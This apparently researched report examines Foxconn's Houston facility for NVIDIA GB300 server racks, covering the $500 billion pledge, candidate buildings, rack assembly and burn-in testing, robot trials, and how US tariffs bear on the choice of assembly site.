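# Foxconn's Houston plant for NVIDIA AI server racks

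## NVIDIA's 2025 pledge and Foxconn's buildings in Houston

The Taiwanese company Foxconn is to assemble AI computing equipment at a factory in Houston, Texas, for NVIDIA, the American company that designs the processors most large AI systems run on. NVIDIA announced the plant in April 2025. In a post last updated on 5 August 2026, NVIDIA still wrote that Foxconn "is building" it, although Reuters had already called it a plant that "produces AI servers for Nvidia" in *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant* (2025). On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA announced another Houston product, a container shipped with its computing equipment already installed and tested. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元* (2026) that it was expected in early 2027.

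Foxconn, the trade name of Hon Hai Precision Industry, is a contract manufacturer that builds other brands' products to order. NVIDIA designs chips and complete systems and hires such companies to make them. Under NVIDIA's US plan, TSMC makes the chips in Phoenix, Arizona, Amkor and SPIL package and test them elsewhere in the state, and Foxconn and Wistron, another Taiwanese contract manufacturer, build systems around them in Texas. Houston is one of several places where Foxconn does this work. In *Foxconn Expands Blackwell Testing and Production With New Factories*, NVIDIA listed facilities in the United States, Mexico and Taiwan.

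The main machine involved is the NVL72 rack, a liquid-cooled cabinet of 36 superchips. A superchip is a board module that joins one central processor to two GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in AI. A full cabinet therefore has 72 GPUs, wired to work as one machine. The GB200 version uses GPUs from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, and the GB300 version uses Blackwell Ultra GPUs. The superchips sit in compute trays, removable drawers that also hold their cooling, network and power connections.

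Houston may ship complete racks, but this is less certain than most coverage suggests. In April 2025, NVIDIA described the planned product as "AI supercomputers". By the summer of 2026, NVIDIA was using the phrase "AI systems, including NVIDIA GB300 tray modules" in a post. A tray is one part of a rack. The word "including" leaves open the possibility of complete racks, but trays are the only Houston product the post names.

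### The pledge and its wording

NVIDIA said in April 2025 that it aimed to make "up to half a trillion dollars of AI infrastructure" on American soil within four years, with TSMC, Foxconn, Wistron, Amkor and SPIL as its partners. With its partners it had commissioned more than a million square feet of manufacturing space, a total that takes in chip work in Arizona as well as the Texas factories. Foxconn's plant would be in Houston and Wistron's in Dallas. NVIDIA expected mass production at both to "ramp up in the next 12-15 months", and the Office of the Texas Governor, in *Governor Abbott Welcomes NVIDIA Investment In Texas* (2025), repeated that schedule on 15 April. Counted from then, the window ran from April to July 2026. (When Wistron's plant opened on 21 July 2026, Lee (2026), in *Wistron opens first US mass-production plant*, called it the first American mass-production plant among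 NVIDIA's contract manufacturers, which would mean that Houston had not got there yet.)

NVIDIA's "up to" $500 billion sets a maximum but no minimum, so output of $100 billion would also satisfy the wording. The White House dropped the qualifier almost immediately, writing in *TRUMP EFFECT* (2025) that NVIDIA had pledged to produce $500 billion. CoStar News wrote in *Foxconn's investment in Houston grows after these Transwestern leases* that NVIDIA planned to spend that sum, which NVIDIA had not promised. Its figure is the value of goods produced and doesn't indicate how much anyone will invest in factories. Apple's own $500 billion pledge, made in February 2025, adds to the confusion because it is about investment and also includes a Foxconn-run server plant in Houston.

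"AI infrastructure" is the looser of the two phrases, since NVIDIA did not define it or say how it would count. A rack sold for $3 million, for example, would add $3 million to the total if counted at its sale price, including its foreign parts, but a small fraction of that if only the work done in Texas counted. It is also unclear whether a chip from Phoenix would count twice, once when it leaves Arizona and again inside a finished rack. When NVIDIA repeated the $500 billion figure in 2026, it added Corning, Lumentum and Coherent to the partners, makers of optical components or fibre that the original announcement had not mentioned. *Built in Fort Worth*, NVIDIA's account of the Wistron opening, uses the phrase "advanced AI platforms" instead. None of this makes the pledge empty, but nobody outside NVIDIA could check it from the published terms.

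NVIDIA's figure of a million square feet doesn't establish the size of the Houston plant either. CommercialSearch's *Foxconn Buys 1 MSF Industrial Campus for $142M* assigned all of it to the two Texas factories, which is not what NVIDIA wrote. Wistron's "Dallas" plant is in Fort Worth, where The Real Deal's *Nvidia Partner Wistron Picks Fort Worth For $761 Million Plant* (2025) put Wistron's two buildings alone at more than a million square feet. The plant that Wistron opened in July 2026 has 324,000 square feet. Houston's share can't be found by subtracting one of these figures from another.

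### What Foxconn owns and rents in Houston

Foxconn came to Houston in 1999 and stayed on the northwest side because of its work for Hewlett-Packard. When it outgrew its first 50,000 square feet, it took a building three times that size, in large part because of the strong electricity supply there.

Much of the available information about Foxconn's later sites comes from the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, with which owners must register commercial building projects for an accessibility review. Each entry lists an address, a floor area, planned dates and an estimated cost. The applicant supplies these details before or during the work, so they are evidence of what Foxconn intended to build, not of what it has spent or finished.

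Foxconn's oldest cluster of buildings is around Fallbrook Drive. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *FOXCONN ROUND UP* (2012), an entry for a small fit-out nearby, lists a Foxconn address on that street. In 2021 Foxconn registered 150,182 square feet at 9625 Fallbrook Pines Drive for making electronic and computer components, at a cost of $3 million, according to the copy of the registration in Zabalist's *FOXCONN TI*. The department's *FOXCONN LEGACY CENTER 2 ITFO* (2022) covers another 66,777 square feet at 8845 Fallbrook Drive.

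In May 2024 the subsidiary Foxconn Assembly LLC registered *Megawatt Fallbrook Phase 2* (2024), a $50 million project at 9625 Fallbrook Pines. It covers 22,541 square feet and consists of three air-conditioned server rooms, with an electrical room and chillers. The cost is about $2,200 a square foot, compared with $20 for work at the same address three years earlier. Spending on that scale pays for power and cooling, which a manufacturer needs if it intends to run the machines it builds. But Foxconn registered the project eleven months before NVIDIA's announcement and named no customer.

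In late November 2024 Foxconn disclosed that it was paying $33.033 million for land and factory buildings in Harris County, which contains most of Houston. TrendForce reported the sum in *Foxconn Leased Texas Plants to Expand AI Server Capacity* (2025) but gave no street address. Every site in this account is in Harris County, so the article isn't enough to link the purchase to any particular one.

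The largest purchase was Fairbanks Logistics Park, four modern warehouses on Fairbanks North Houston Road. Ingrasys, a Foxconn subsidiary, bought it for $142 million from Dalfen Industrial, which had paid $90.6 million less than two years before. Mahoney's *Tech giant Foxconn creating 600 jobs with $450M Houston investment* dated the acquisition to March 2025, while CoStar News put the sale in early May, when Dalfen made it public. Sources also differ slightly on the park's size. CoStar News's total for all of Foxconn's 2025 deals implies about 1.03 million square feet for the park, but the four buildings listed by CommercialSearch add up to 1,011,521.

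Foxconn was already in the park. In September 2024 it registered storage racking at number 8718 with the department (*Foxconn*), and two months later it registered an office and warehouse fit-out of 43,601 square feet (*Foxconn 8718 Fairbanks*, 2024). These records are consistent with what Dalfen's chief executive told CoStar News, that Foxconn leased one building and came back "very shortly thereafter" to ask for the whole park.

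In June 2025 Foxconn Assembly leased two more buildings less than a mile away, at 8118 and 8228 Houston Avenue, with a combined 601,680 square feet. The $56.6 million usually cited is the value of the leases over terms of 122 and 124 months, according to TrendForce. That works out to a little over $9 per square foot per year. Adding this rent to the purchase price of Fairbanks or to a construction budget would mix two different kinds of spending.

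The most quoted figures, $450 million of investment and 600 direct jobs, come from the Greater Houston Partnership, the city's chamber of commerce, which published them at the end of April 2025, before the two leases. In the description Mahoney quoted, the Partnership said Foxconn was "expanding production lines in North Houston to build an AI server" but did not say whose server it was. The figures describe Foxconn's expansion, which was for at least two customers, so they don't show that NVIDIA's plant costs $450 million. News reports could give that impression because they linked the money to Fairbanks, often with a paragraph about NVIDIA's plans directly below.

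### Which building is NVIDIA's

The April 2025 announcement gave no address, and Nelson noted in *NVIDIA to Develop Two AI Supercomputer Manufacturing Plants in Texas* that the company had shared no further real estate details. Six months later, NVIDIA (2025) gave a building size exact enough that it should be traceable. It said that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had shown how Foxconn was using simulation software to design its "new 242,287-square-foot facility" in Houston for NVIDIA systems.

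By size alone, the best match is 8710 Fairbanks North Houston Road, which has 244,128 square feet. The difference of 1,841 square feet is under one per cent, and two people measuring the same warehouse by different rules could easily differ by that much. But nothing else connects the building with NVIDIA, and its size fits Apple's planned Houston plant almost as well, which was given as a round 250,000 square feet. *Houston's Manufacturing Renaissance* (Schultz, 2025), written for the Greater Houston Partnership, described the Apple plant as an extension of a complex that Foxconn already operated in northwest Harris County, and treated NVIDIA's as a separate project.

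Number 8718 is the only Fairbanks building with a reported customer, which is Apple. The Real Deal linked it to Apple servers in July 2026 in *Foxconn to pour $72M into Apple AI server manufacturing facility in Houston* (2026). The $71.9 million project covers 74,312 square feet, made up of an office, a production area and a breakroom, and is due to be finished in January 2027. The state entry, as copied in Zabalist's *Foxconn*, lists Ingrasys as the owner and does not name a customer, so the evidence for the link to Apple comes from the press and from Q-Edge, another Foxconn subsidiary. According to The Real Deal, Q-Edge leases the Fairbanks buildings and notified a federal trade body in December 2025 that it would make motherboards there, as well as AI servers for Apple's data centres.

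The report casts some doubt on 8710 as the NVIDIA building, if Q-Edge does lease the whole park. It also casts some doubt on 8702, where Q-Edge is the registered owner in *Project Eagle* (2025), a $50 million fit-out. However, the park's four buildings have room for more than one customer, and Q-Edge may have customers other than NVIDIA.

The Houston Avenue leases look more promising. *Project Nine* (2025), registered in September 2025, lists Foxconn as the tenant for the fitting-out of 8118 Houston Avenue as a "Data Center Support Facility for a confidential client". At $150 million, it is by far the most expensive of these projects. The planned completion date was 7 April 2026, around the start of NVIDIA's 12-to-15-month window, and the registration came seven weeks before Huang presented a new Houston factory that was still being designed. The lease is also in Foxconn Assembly's name,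 not Q-Edge's.

The floor area is inconclusive. Foxconn registered 418,000 square feet over two storeys, which would fit in a 242,287-square-foot shell with a partial upper floor or in a larger shell, and only the combined size of the two leased buildings is public. A confidential client could also be Apple, whose plant was likewise due in 2026.

| Site | Date | Size (sq ft) | Cost | Foxconn subsidiary | Reported customer |
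|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8118 Houston Avenue | Leased June 2025; fit-out registered September 2025 | 418,000 over two storeys | $150m fit-out | Foxconn Assembly | "Confidential client" |
| 8228 Houston Avenue | Leased June 2025 | 601,680 together with 8118 | Share of $56.6m in rent | Foxconn Assembly | None |
| 8710 Fairbanks | Bought 2025 | 244,128 | Share of $142m purchase | Ingrasys; Q-Edge as tenant | None for this building |
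| 8702 Fairbanks | Bought 2025; fit-out registered June 2025 | 258,204, of which 151,618 in the fit-out | $50m fit-out | Ingrasys; Q-Edge | None for this building |
| 8718 Fairbanks | In use from 2024; expansion registered July 2026 | 287,470, of which 74,312 in the expansion | $71.9m expansion | Ingrasys; Q-Edge | Apple |
| Harris County, no address | November 2024 | Not published | $33.0m purchase | Not published | None |

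The match remains unproven. 8118 Houston Avenue is the most likely candidate based on timing, cost and subsidiary, but 8710 Fairbanks is the closest in size. A separate floor area for 8118 Houston Avenue would help considerably in deciding between them. If it were about 242,000 square feet, the other leased building would have to be about 359,000, and the case for Houston Avenue would be very strong.

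## How the server racks are put together and tested

The work in Houston comes near the end of a long production chain. When Wistron opened its Fort Worth plant in July 2026, Jensen Huang said that the machine built around the GB300 superchip had 1.5 million parts, weighed two tons and cost $4 million, according to NVIDIA. He also said that Wistron was "producing them like phones", although the Fort Worth plant makes the superchips, not the whole machine.

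A GB300 NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays, each holding two superchips. Nine switch trays connect the 72 GPUs to one another through copper cables at the back of the rack. Power shelves convert the building's supply to direct current, and pipes carry coolant to metal plates pressed against the hottest chips.

### Where the parts come from

TSMC makes the GPUs. Kwon (2026), in *엔비디아 부사장 "美 제조업 부흥, 인간·기계 협업에 달렸다*, reported that some of NVIDIA's advanced chips come from TSMC's Arizona plant, but did not name the models or give their share. The GPUs in a Houston rack could therefore have been made in the United States or Taiwan.

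After a wafer is finished, another plant packages the chips by cutting up the wafer and mounting the GPU dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. In April 2025, NVIDIA planned for Amkor and SPIL to do this work in Arizona. But Amkor only broke ground on its Arizona site in October 2025, when TSMC still did this packaging in Taiwan, so wafers made in Arizona had to be shipped there and back. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron also made the high-bandwidth memory in Asia when NVIDIA launched Blackwell Ultra. NVIDIA has not reported that packaging or memory production moved to the United States in 2026.

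Wistron began mass production of the first American-made GB300 compute baseboard on 21 July 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Wistron launches first US-made Nvidia GB300 compute baseboard*). Any GB300 tray that Foxconn assembled in Houston before that date almost certainly contained imported boards.

The origin of the switch trays, cables, power shelves and cooling parts in Houston's racks is not public. Taiwan is the most likely source for many of them. NVIDIA wrote in June 2026 that more than a million rack components for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell Ultra, "come together in Taiwan" from 25 factory sites. Coherent, which makes laser material in Sherman, Texas, is an American source for the optical parts that carry data between racks. But the expansion that NVIDIA is backing in Sherman had only just broken ground in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's Huang pledges AI will boost manufacturing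 jobs* (2026).

In April 2025 NVIDIA said that its partners' factories would produce AI supercomputers "entirely in the U.S." By late 2026 American plants could make some of the chips and the superchip boards, and could assemble trays and racks. The clearest gaps were chip packaging and memory, which every GPU needs. NVIDIA's statement is defensible if "produce" means final assembly, but making the whole machine in the U.S. was still a goal.

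### From board to finished rack

Board assembly comes first and is the most automated stage. Machines place components on a circuit board and solder them, and cameras check the result. Wistron trains its inspection software partly on artificial images of defects, and NVIDIA's *Wistron Accelerates and Scales Advanced Manufacturing of AI Infrastructure* reports that this improved detection by 5 to 20 per cent.

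Compute tray assembly, which manufacturers call Level 10, needs far more handwork. Workers fix the superchips into the drawer, add the cooling plates and the heat-conducting material under them, and connect power, network cables and leak sensors. Shedletsky writes in *Instrumental Taps AI and Accelerated Computing to Speed Server Production With NVIDIA* that each rack has more than 30 trays of all kinds, each with hundreds of connectors. Shedletsky runs Instrumental, which sells camera inspection for these lines, and so has an interest in stressing the difficulty, but the list of common faults is specific: latches not fully closed, partly inserted plugs, bent pins, badly routed cables, damaged thermal material and misaligned leak sensors.

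Such small faults matter because a rack has so many connections. Suppose a rack has 30 trays with 200 connectors each, or 6,000 in all, and workers get one in every 10,000 wrong, which would be an excellent rate for most products. The average rack would then have 0.6 bad connections, and about 45 per cent of racks would have at least one and go back for repair.

In the next stage, rack integration, workers slide the trays into the cabinet and connect them to the cabling, power supply and coolant pipes. Manufacturers usually check for leaks by filling the cooling loop with pressurized gas and watching for a drop in pressure, because leaking gas does not harm electronics. Workers add the coolant after this test. Technicians then switch the rack on, confirm that every GPU and link responds, and run the machine at full load for an extended period, a stage known as burn-in. Heat and vibration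 can expose a weak joint or a marginal cable that passed every earlier check. After burn-in, the rack is ready for packing.

Much can go wrong at these later stages. Press reports from late 2024 and early 2025 blamed slow deliveries of the first GB200 racks on overheating, coolant leaks and faulty links between GPUs. Those were the problems of a new design and are not evidence about GB300 racks in 2026.

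For Houston itself, the public evidence thins out after the tray.

| Stage | Evidence for Houston | Evidence from other plants |
|---|---|---|
| Board assembly | None for NVIDIA boards | Wistron in Fort Worth |
| Compute tray assembly | NVIDIA names GB300 tray modules as a Houston product | Instrumental's inspection work across NVIDIA's suppliers |
| Rack integration | Reuters places it there, without detail | Foxconn's Blackwell factories in Mexico and Taiwan, in outline |
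| Leak and pressure checks | None | General industry practice |
| Power-on and functional tests | None | Instrumental, for trays |
| Full-load testing | None | Wistron's burn-in rooms |
| Packing | None | None |

The only evidence that Foxconn assembles complete racks in Houston is one clause in Reuters' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* (2026), which identifies Foxconn's lines there as the place "where Nvidia's Blackwell GPU server racks are built". The article includes neither the number of racks nor a description of how Foxconn builds them. If the plant shipped only trays, it would still need to test them, but another site could do the leak check on the full cooling loop and the burn-in of the whole rack.

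### Why testing can limit output

Burn-in takes as much electricity as real use. A factory therefore needs the power supply and cooling of a small data centre, and two simple relations govern what it can ship:

- electrical supply needed = racks under test × power per rack
- racks finished per day = racks under test ÷ days each rack spends on test

A GB300 NVL72 rack draws roughly 140 kilowatts at full load. Foxconn has not published its test times, so this example assumes four days. With 100 racks under test, the factory needs 14 megawatts before cooling and finishes 25 racks a day. If the power supply cannot grow, the factory can ship more only by shortening the test. Cutting it to two days would double output to 50 racks a day, but would risk sending weak racks to customers.

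Retesting failed racks uses up the same capacity. If one rack in five fails and has to repeat the full test, the average time on test rises from four days to five, and output falls from 25 racks a day to 20 with the same electricity supply. This is why manufacturers care so much about first-pass yield, the share of units that pass at the first attempt. In the June 2026 post, NVIDIA wrote that Foxconn had raised its first-pass yield by 3 per cent with software that checks whether workers follow the assembly procedure. Shedletsky says Instrumental's system saves up to 14 days on final system builds, though this is a vendor's best case.

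At Huang's price of $4 million per rack, meeting the $500 billion pledge with racks alone would take 125,000 of them, or about 86 a day for four years. If each rack were tested for four days, about 340 would be under test at any moment, drawing about 48 megawatts. That is a lot for one factory but manageable across several, so electricity for testing would not by itself make the pledge unachievable.

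In Houston, Foxconn's Fallbrook server rooms or the "Data Center Support Facility" on Houston Avenue could house such tests, though neither registration mentions testing.

### Boards from Fort Worth

Wistron's plant, about 250 miles from Houston, makes the most important part of Foxconn's trays. The plant cost about $700 million and had created more than 500 jobs by the time it opened, with 1,000 expected by the end of 2026. One of its two production cells makes the GB300 superchip. The other will make the Vera Rubin superchip, which goes into a different rack.

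NVIDIA wrote that the plant was "scaling up this year to produce tens of thousands of boards per month", a target for both products together. If the plant made 10,000 GB300 superchips a month, they would fill 277 racks at 36 each, or about nine racks a day. On the assumptions above, testing that many would take 37 rack positions and a little over 5 megawatts.

In its account of the opening, NVIDIA did not say where the boards go. According to StorageReview's *Wistron’s $700M Fort Worth Plant Becomes the First U.S. Site*, Wistron intends the plant to serve local customers, which could include Foxconn in Houston as well as other server makers. Wistron may also keep some of the boards for the complete systems it assembles and tests elsewhere. It is plausible that the Houston plant receives boards from Fort Worth, but no source confirms a shipment.

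### The simulated factory

Foxconn planned the Houston plant with a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the building and its equipment. NVIDIA's *Foxconn Develops Physical AI-Enabled Smart Factories With Digital Twins* describes engineers using Siemens software, built on NVIDIA's Omniverse simulation tools, to fit together all the mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems before construction. If a pipe would run through a cable duct, engineers can fix the problem in a few minutes at a computer instead of a week on site. Foxconn also used the simulation to plan mobile robot routes and camera-based quality checks, TechInformed reported.

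Leo Guo, who heads a Foxconn robotics division, told NVIDIA that Foxconn believed it could cut factory planning and set-up time by about half. Foxconn can also simulate airflow up to 150 times faster than before, in minutes instead of hours, which is useful because the machines in its factories give off a lot of heat. These claims cover Foxconn's factories in general, and neither company has published a figure for time or money saved in Houston. NVIDIA is also not a neutral judge of the simulation software, because it sells it.

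Foxconn also wants to use digital twins to copy whole production lines from one country to another. According to NVIDIA, Foxconn built a twin for its plant in Guadalajara, Mexico, where it meant to make other Blackwell systems. NVIDIA wrote in 2024 that Foxconn planned to replicate its lines to unified standards. If Foxconn did that in Texas, the assembly steps in Houston should closely resemble those in Taiwan and Mexico. Evidence from those plants would then be more relevant to Houston, though it could not show which of the steps Houston performs.

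### Humanoid robots and robot arms

In June 2025 Reuters reported that Foxconn and NVIDIA were discussing humanoid robots for the Houston plant, with a target of the first quarter of 2026. Foxconn had been training robots to pick up and place objects, insert cables and do assembly work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia products could be made using humanoid robots for the first time*. Foxconn confirmed the plan that October and, in a statement quoted by Reuters, named the software as NVIDIA's Isaac GR00T N, an AI model that turns what a robot sees and the instructions it receives into movements. Developers train and test such robots in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, before using them with real equipment.

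One objection to using humanoid robots is that a tray on an assembly line stays in one place, at a known height and under good light, and the robot has no stairs to climb. TBPN Digest's *Nvidia and Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant* (2025), a summary of a talk show, noted that specialised arms have historically done better at narrow, repeated tasks and raised the possibility that the human form was for marketing. Christa, in *Humanoid Robots are Set to Assemble Nvidia's GB300 Servers in the USA*, found that the Reuters report gave no specific advantage of humanoids over standard industrial robots, and listed cost, maintenance and flexibility as open questions.

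Foxconn chose Houston for humanoid robots partly because the plant was newer and had more room than its existing AI server plants. The company also wanted a "benchmark AI smart factory", which suggests that marketing played a part. Guo gave a stronger reason in March 2026 at GTC, NVIDIA's developer conference: robots in a working factory collect data that engineers can use to improve the next version. That is a good argument for putting robots on the line early, but it doesn't favor humanoids, since a fixed robot arm collects data too. A human shape would be more useful if one robot had to move between workstations designed for people, though the robot could do that on wheels instead of legs.

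Foxconn chose wheels for its humanoids. At the same conference, Wei-Jiun Lee, one of its senior robotics engineers, said the company would put "fewer than 10" humanoids on a GB300 server line in Houston in mid-April, a few weeks after the original target. Tuddenham and Sahota (2026) reported in *Foxconn’s Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says* that the robots on show had wheeled bases and fixed grippers, and that they moved parts, handled materials and fastened screws. The demonstration did not include cable insertion, one of the harder tasks in the 2025 plan, and Lee had no timeline for more difficult work.

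No public source confirms that these robots started in April. The closest evidence is NVIDIA's June 2026 post, which mentions wheeled humanoids "operating in its factories" but does not name the factories. So the best available number for Houston is a plan for fewer than ten, and neither company has published a success rate for them. By November, Foxconn was giving more prominence to industrial and medical robots, according to *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype* (Liao, 2026), which covered the company's annual technology show.

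The evidence is better for a pair of robot arms running software from the Pittsburgh company Skild AI. The arms place a busbar, a thick metal conductor that carries current through the tray, then add a block to hold it in position, drive 16 screws and remove the block. People were still doing this job on a Foxconn line in March 2026, according to Skild AI's *The Reindustrial Revolution* (2026). In September NVIDIA wrote that the three companies "are deploying" the arms for Blackwell assembly.

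Skild's cofounder Abhinav Gupta said the same month that the newest software had reached 98.9 per cent accuracy at "the NVIDIA factory" after three hours of training data. The previous version had needed three days of data to reach 95 per cent. *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain* (Crow, 2026) identified the factory as the Houston plant and described the work there as a test, with the software ready to install in 2027. Gupta did not define accuracy. If 98.9 per cent was the rate for a single screw, the arms would drive all 16 correctly about 84 per cent of the time.

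In October, NVIDIA published more detailed results, which Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026) presented as an improvement in critical assembly steps. ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»* (2026) gave the figures alongside NVIDIA's own targets:

| Task | Success rate | Target | Time | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit busbar and 16 screws | Over 95% | 99.5% | 160 seconds | 124 seconds |
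| Plug in four cables | 90–95% | Not given | About 40 seconds per cable | 72 seconds for all four |

At 40 seconds each, four cables take 160 seconds, more than twice the target. If the success rate is also per cable, the robot gets all four right in 66 to 81 per cent of trays. NVIDIA judged the system not ready for wide use, partly because the two arms did not coordinate well enough when inserting connectors.

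These trials were on tester trays, which NVIDIA uses to check its computing systems before delivery. ServerNews did not name a plant. Factories make fairly few tester trays and the design changes often, so it is sensible to try adaptable robots where a purpose-built machine would be hard to justify. But the busbar and 16 screws closely match Skild's task, which suggests that the much-publicised work on "Blackwell production lines" may also have been on test equipment rather than the trays customers receive.

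## Tariffs and the other reasons for assembling in Texas

NVIDIA announced the Houston plant on 14 April 2025, twelve days after President Trump set new tariffs on almost every country. Three days before the announcement, Trump had exempted computers, including AI servers, and in December 2026 a finished rack from Taiwan probably still entered the United States duty-free. If tariffs explain the plant, they are mostly tariffs that the companies feared they would have to pay later.

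### The tariffs since April 2025

The US normally charges no duty on servers, so only special tariffs matter. On 2 April 2025, Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to set a rate for each country, including 32 per cent for Taiwan. On 11 April he exempted smartphones, computers and chips, retroactive to 5 April. TweakTown's *President Trump removes tariffs off semiconductors, PC chips headed to the US* reported that the exemption covered $390 billion of imports and was meant to give companies time to move production to the United States.

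On 13 April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the exempt electronics would face separate semiconductor tariffs within a month or two. The next day, when NVIDIA published its plan, his department disclosed an investigation into imports of chips and products that contain them. The investigation fell under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president tax imports on national security grounds.

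The tariff took nine months to arrive and was much milder than Lutnick had warned. Trump's proclamation of 14 January 2026, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, in the Federal Register, put a 25 per cent duty on "a very narrow category of semiconductors" and products containing them. It exempted imports for US data centres, repairs, research and several other uses. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* described the targeted goods as "not intended for use in the United States".

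A GB300 rack appears to fall outside this duty even without the data-centre exemption. According to ECIA, a trade group for electronic components, the duty applies only to chips within two ranges of computing performance and memory bandwidth. These ranges cover chips such as NVIDIA's older H200 and AMD's MI325X, and the higher range stops at a memory bandwidth of 6,200 gigabytes per second. The rack's Blackwell Ultra GPUs each reach about 8,000 gigabytes per second. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, credited the data-centre exemption with letting in $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 with little or no duty paid. For Blackwell machines, the technical limits alone should have been enough to avoid the duty.

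The country tariffs lost their legal basis on 20 February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, as the law firm Troutman (2026) summarised it. Trump replaced them with a temporary 10 per cent tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. When that expired in July, his administration imposed duties of 10 to 12.5 per cent on 60 economies for failing to ban imports made with forced labour. The customs agency's guidance, *Section 301 Forced Labor Import Duties* (CBP 2026), lists a combined rate of 10 per cent for Taiwanese goods, including any ordinary duty. The rate for Mexican goods is also 10 per cent, unless they enter duty-free under USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada.

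It is less certain that servers escape the July duties. These exempt "semiconductor articles", but as January's 25 per cent duty uses that term, it excludes Blackwell racks, which is why they escape that duty. If the term means the same in July's duties, the racks would need an exemption from a separate list of product codes. Steptoe's *From IEEPA to Section 301* found that the administration had largely carried forward the earlier exemptions, which included computers, so a zero rate is likely but unconfirmed.

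| Period | Rate for most Taiwanese goods | Finished AI server from Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| April to August 2025 | 10% (32% announced, then suspended) | Exempt |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | 20% (15% agreed in January 2026) | Exempt |
| February to July 2026 | 10% | Probably exempt |
| From 24 July 2026 | 10%, including ordinary duty | Probably exempt |
| Proposed in November 2026 | 15%, including ordinary duty | Exempt in the draft, if it counts as IT equipment |

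The last row comes from a separate investigation into countries that Washington accuses of building too much factory capacity. *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported a draft tariff ceiling of 15 per cent for Taiwan and no finding yet on Mexico, with no tariffs from the investigation in effect. The draft excludes IT equipment, whatever its use, according to *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* (안, 2026).

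The 15 per cent ceiling matches the rate that Taiwan negotiated in January 2026. Under the same deal, a Taiwanese company building a US chip plant may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of Section 232 duties, and 1.5 times once the plant is finished. This incentive helps TSMC much more directly than Foxconn, because assembling racks does not add chip capacity.

The tariff credit that could matter most to Houston is a proposed "offset" for companies investing in American semiconductor production and parts of its supply chain. January's proclamation envisaged it in a second phase, alongside wider chip tariffs, but it does not exist yet. Lutnick has since said that companies committing to US manufacturing would be exempt, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. The government was due to review the data-centre chip market by 1 July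 2026, but Stan's (2026) *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* noted in late August that it had published nothing. By then, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* had covered reports that the data-centre exemption might end. The exemption was still under review in late October.

### Three ways to bring in a rack

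A company can import a finished rack from Taiwan or Mexico, or assemble it in Houston from imported parts. If it assembles in Houston, it pays the duty rate that applies to each part. This can put Houston at a disadvantage, because power supplies and cables usually have different customs codes from computers and did not get the exemption that computers had in 2025.

Take Jensen Huang's price of $4 million for a rack. Suppose $3 million of that is superchip boards, $500,000 is switch trays and other computer parts, $300,000 is power, cabling and cooling equipment, and $200,000 is Foxconn's work and profit. The split is invented for the example. It also assumes that the imported parts come from Taiwan and that the power, cabling and cooling equipment pays 10 per cent. At the rates in force in December 2026, the duty would be:

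| Route | If computers and their parts are exempt | If they pay the July duty |
|---|---|---|
| Finished rack from Taiwan | $0 | $400,000 |
| Finished rack from Mexico, qualifying under USMCA | $0 | $0 |
| Houston, with imported superchip boards | $30,000 | $380,000 |
| Houston, with superchip boards from Fort Worth | $30,000 | $80,000 |

The July duty probably does not apply to servers. If it does not, assembling a rack in Houston costs $30,000 more in duty than importing one from Taiwan or Mexico. If it does, Houston assembly saves money compared with importing from Taiwan, but the saving is small unless the boards are American. With boards from Wistron's Fort Worth plant, the saving reaches $320,000 a rack, leaving aside any duty Wistron pays on its own components. In neither case does Houston assembly save money compared with importing a qualifying rack from Mexico.

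Whether a rack assembled in Mexico qualifies under USMCA's rules of origin depends on how much of the work happens there. Sliding finished Taiwanese trays into a cabinet in Guadalajara might not be enough, and the importer could then owe $400,000 in duty on each rack. American boards could lower that duty, because CBP's guidance lets importers deduct the value of American components from some goods assembled abroad. If the rack met the conditions, the duty would apply to the remaining $1 million and come to $100,000, only $20,000 more than in Houston.

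A foreign-trade zone would not remove Houston's $30,000 in duties either. A manufacturer in one of these zones can normally bring in parts, build a product and pay the finished product's rate, which is zero for a server. CBP ruled this out for the July duties by fixing the rate when the parts enter the zone.

Higher wages in Texas add little to the cost of a rack. Neither company has published how much labour a rack needs, but if it takes 200 hours, at $40 an hour in Texas and $8 in Mexico including benefits, assembly in Texas would cost $6,400 more, or 0.16 per cent of the rack's price. That difference would matter little to a customer that wanted its racks a few weeks earlier.

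Under a broad second-phase tariff of 25 per cent, with no data-centre exemption, the duty on a rack from Taiwan would be $1 million. It would be the same for a rack from Mexico unless the tariff exempted USMCA goods. The duty on a rack assembled in Houston with imported boards would be about $905,000, because the tariff would also apply to most of its parts. Assembly alone would therefore save about $95,000. If an offset also freed the computer parts from duty, the saving would rise to $970,000, about ten times as much, so the details of the offset matter far more to Foxconn and its customers than the place of final assembly.

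### Tariffs as a motive

The best evidence for a tariff motive comes from Foxconn. Its chairman, Young Liu, said on an earnings call in March 2025 that tariffs were giving his customers' chief executives a headache and that more of them were planning to manufacture in the United States. The White House claimed NVIDIA's announcement as a success for Trump. The timing also fits, since Lutnick threatened chip tariffs on 13 April and NVIDIA made its pledge the next day.

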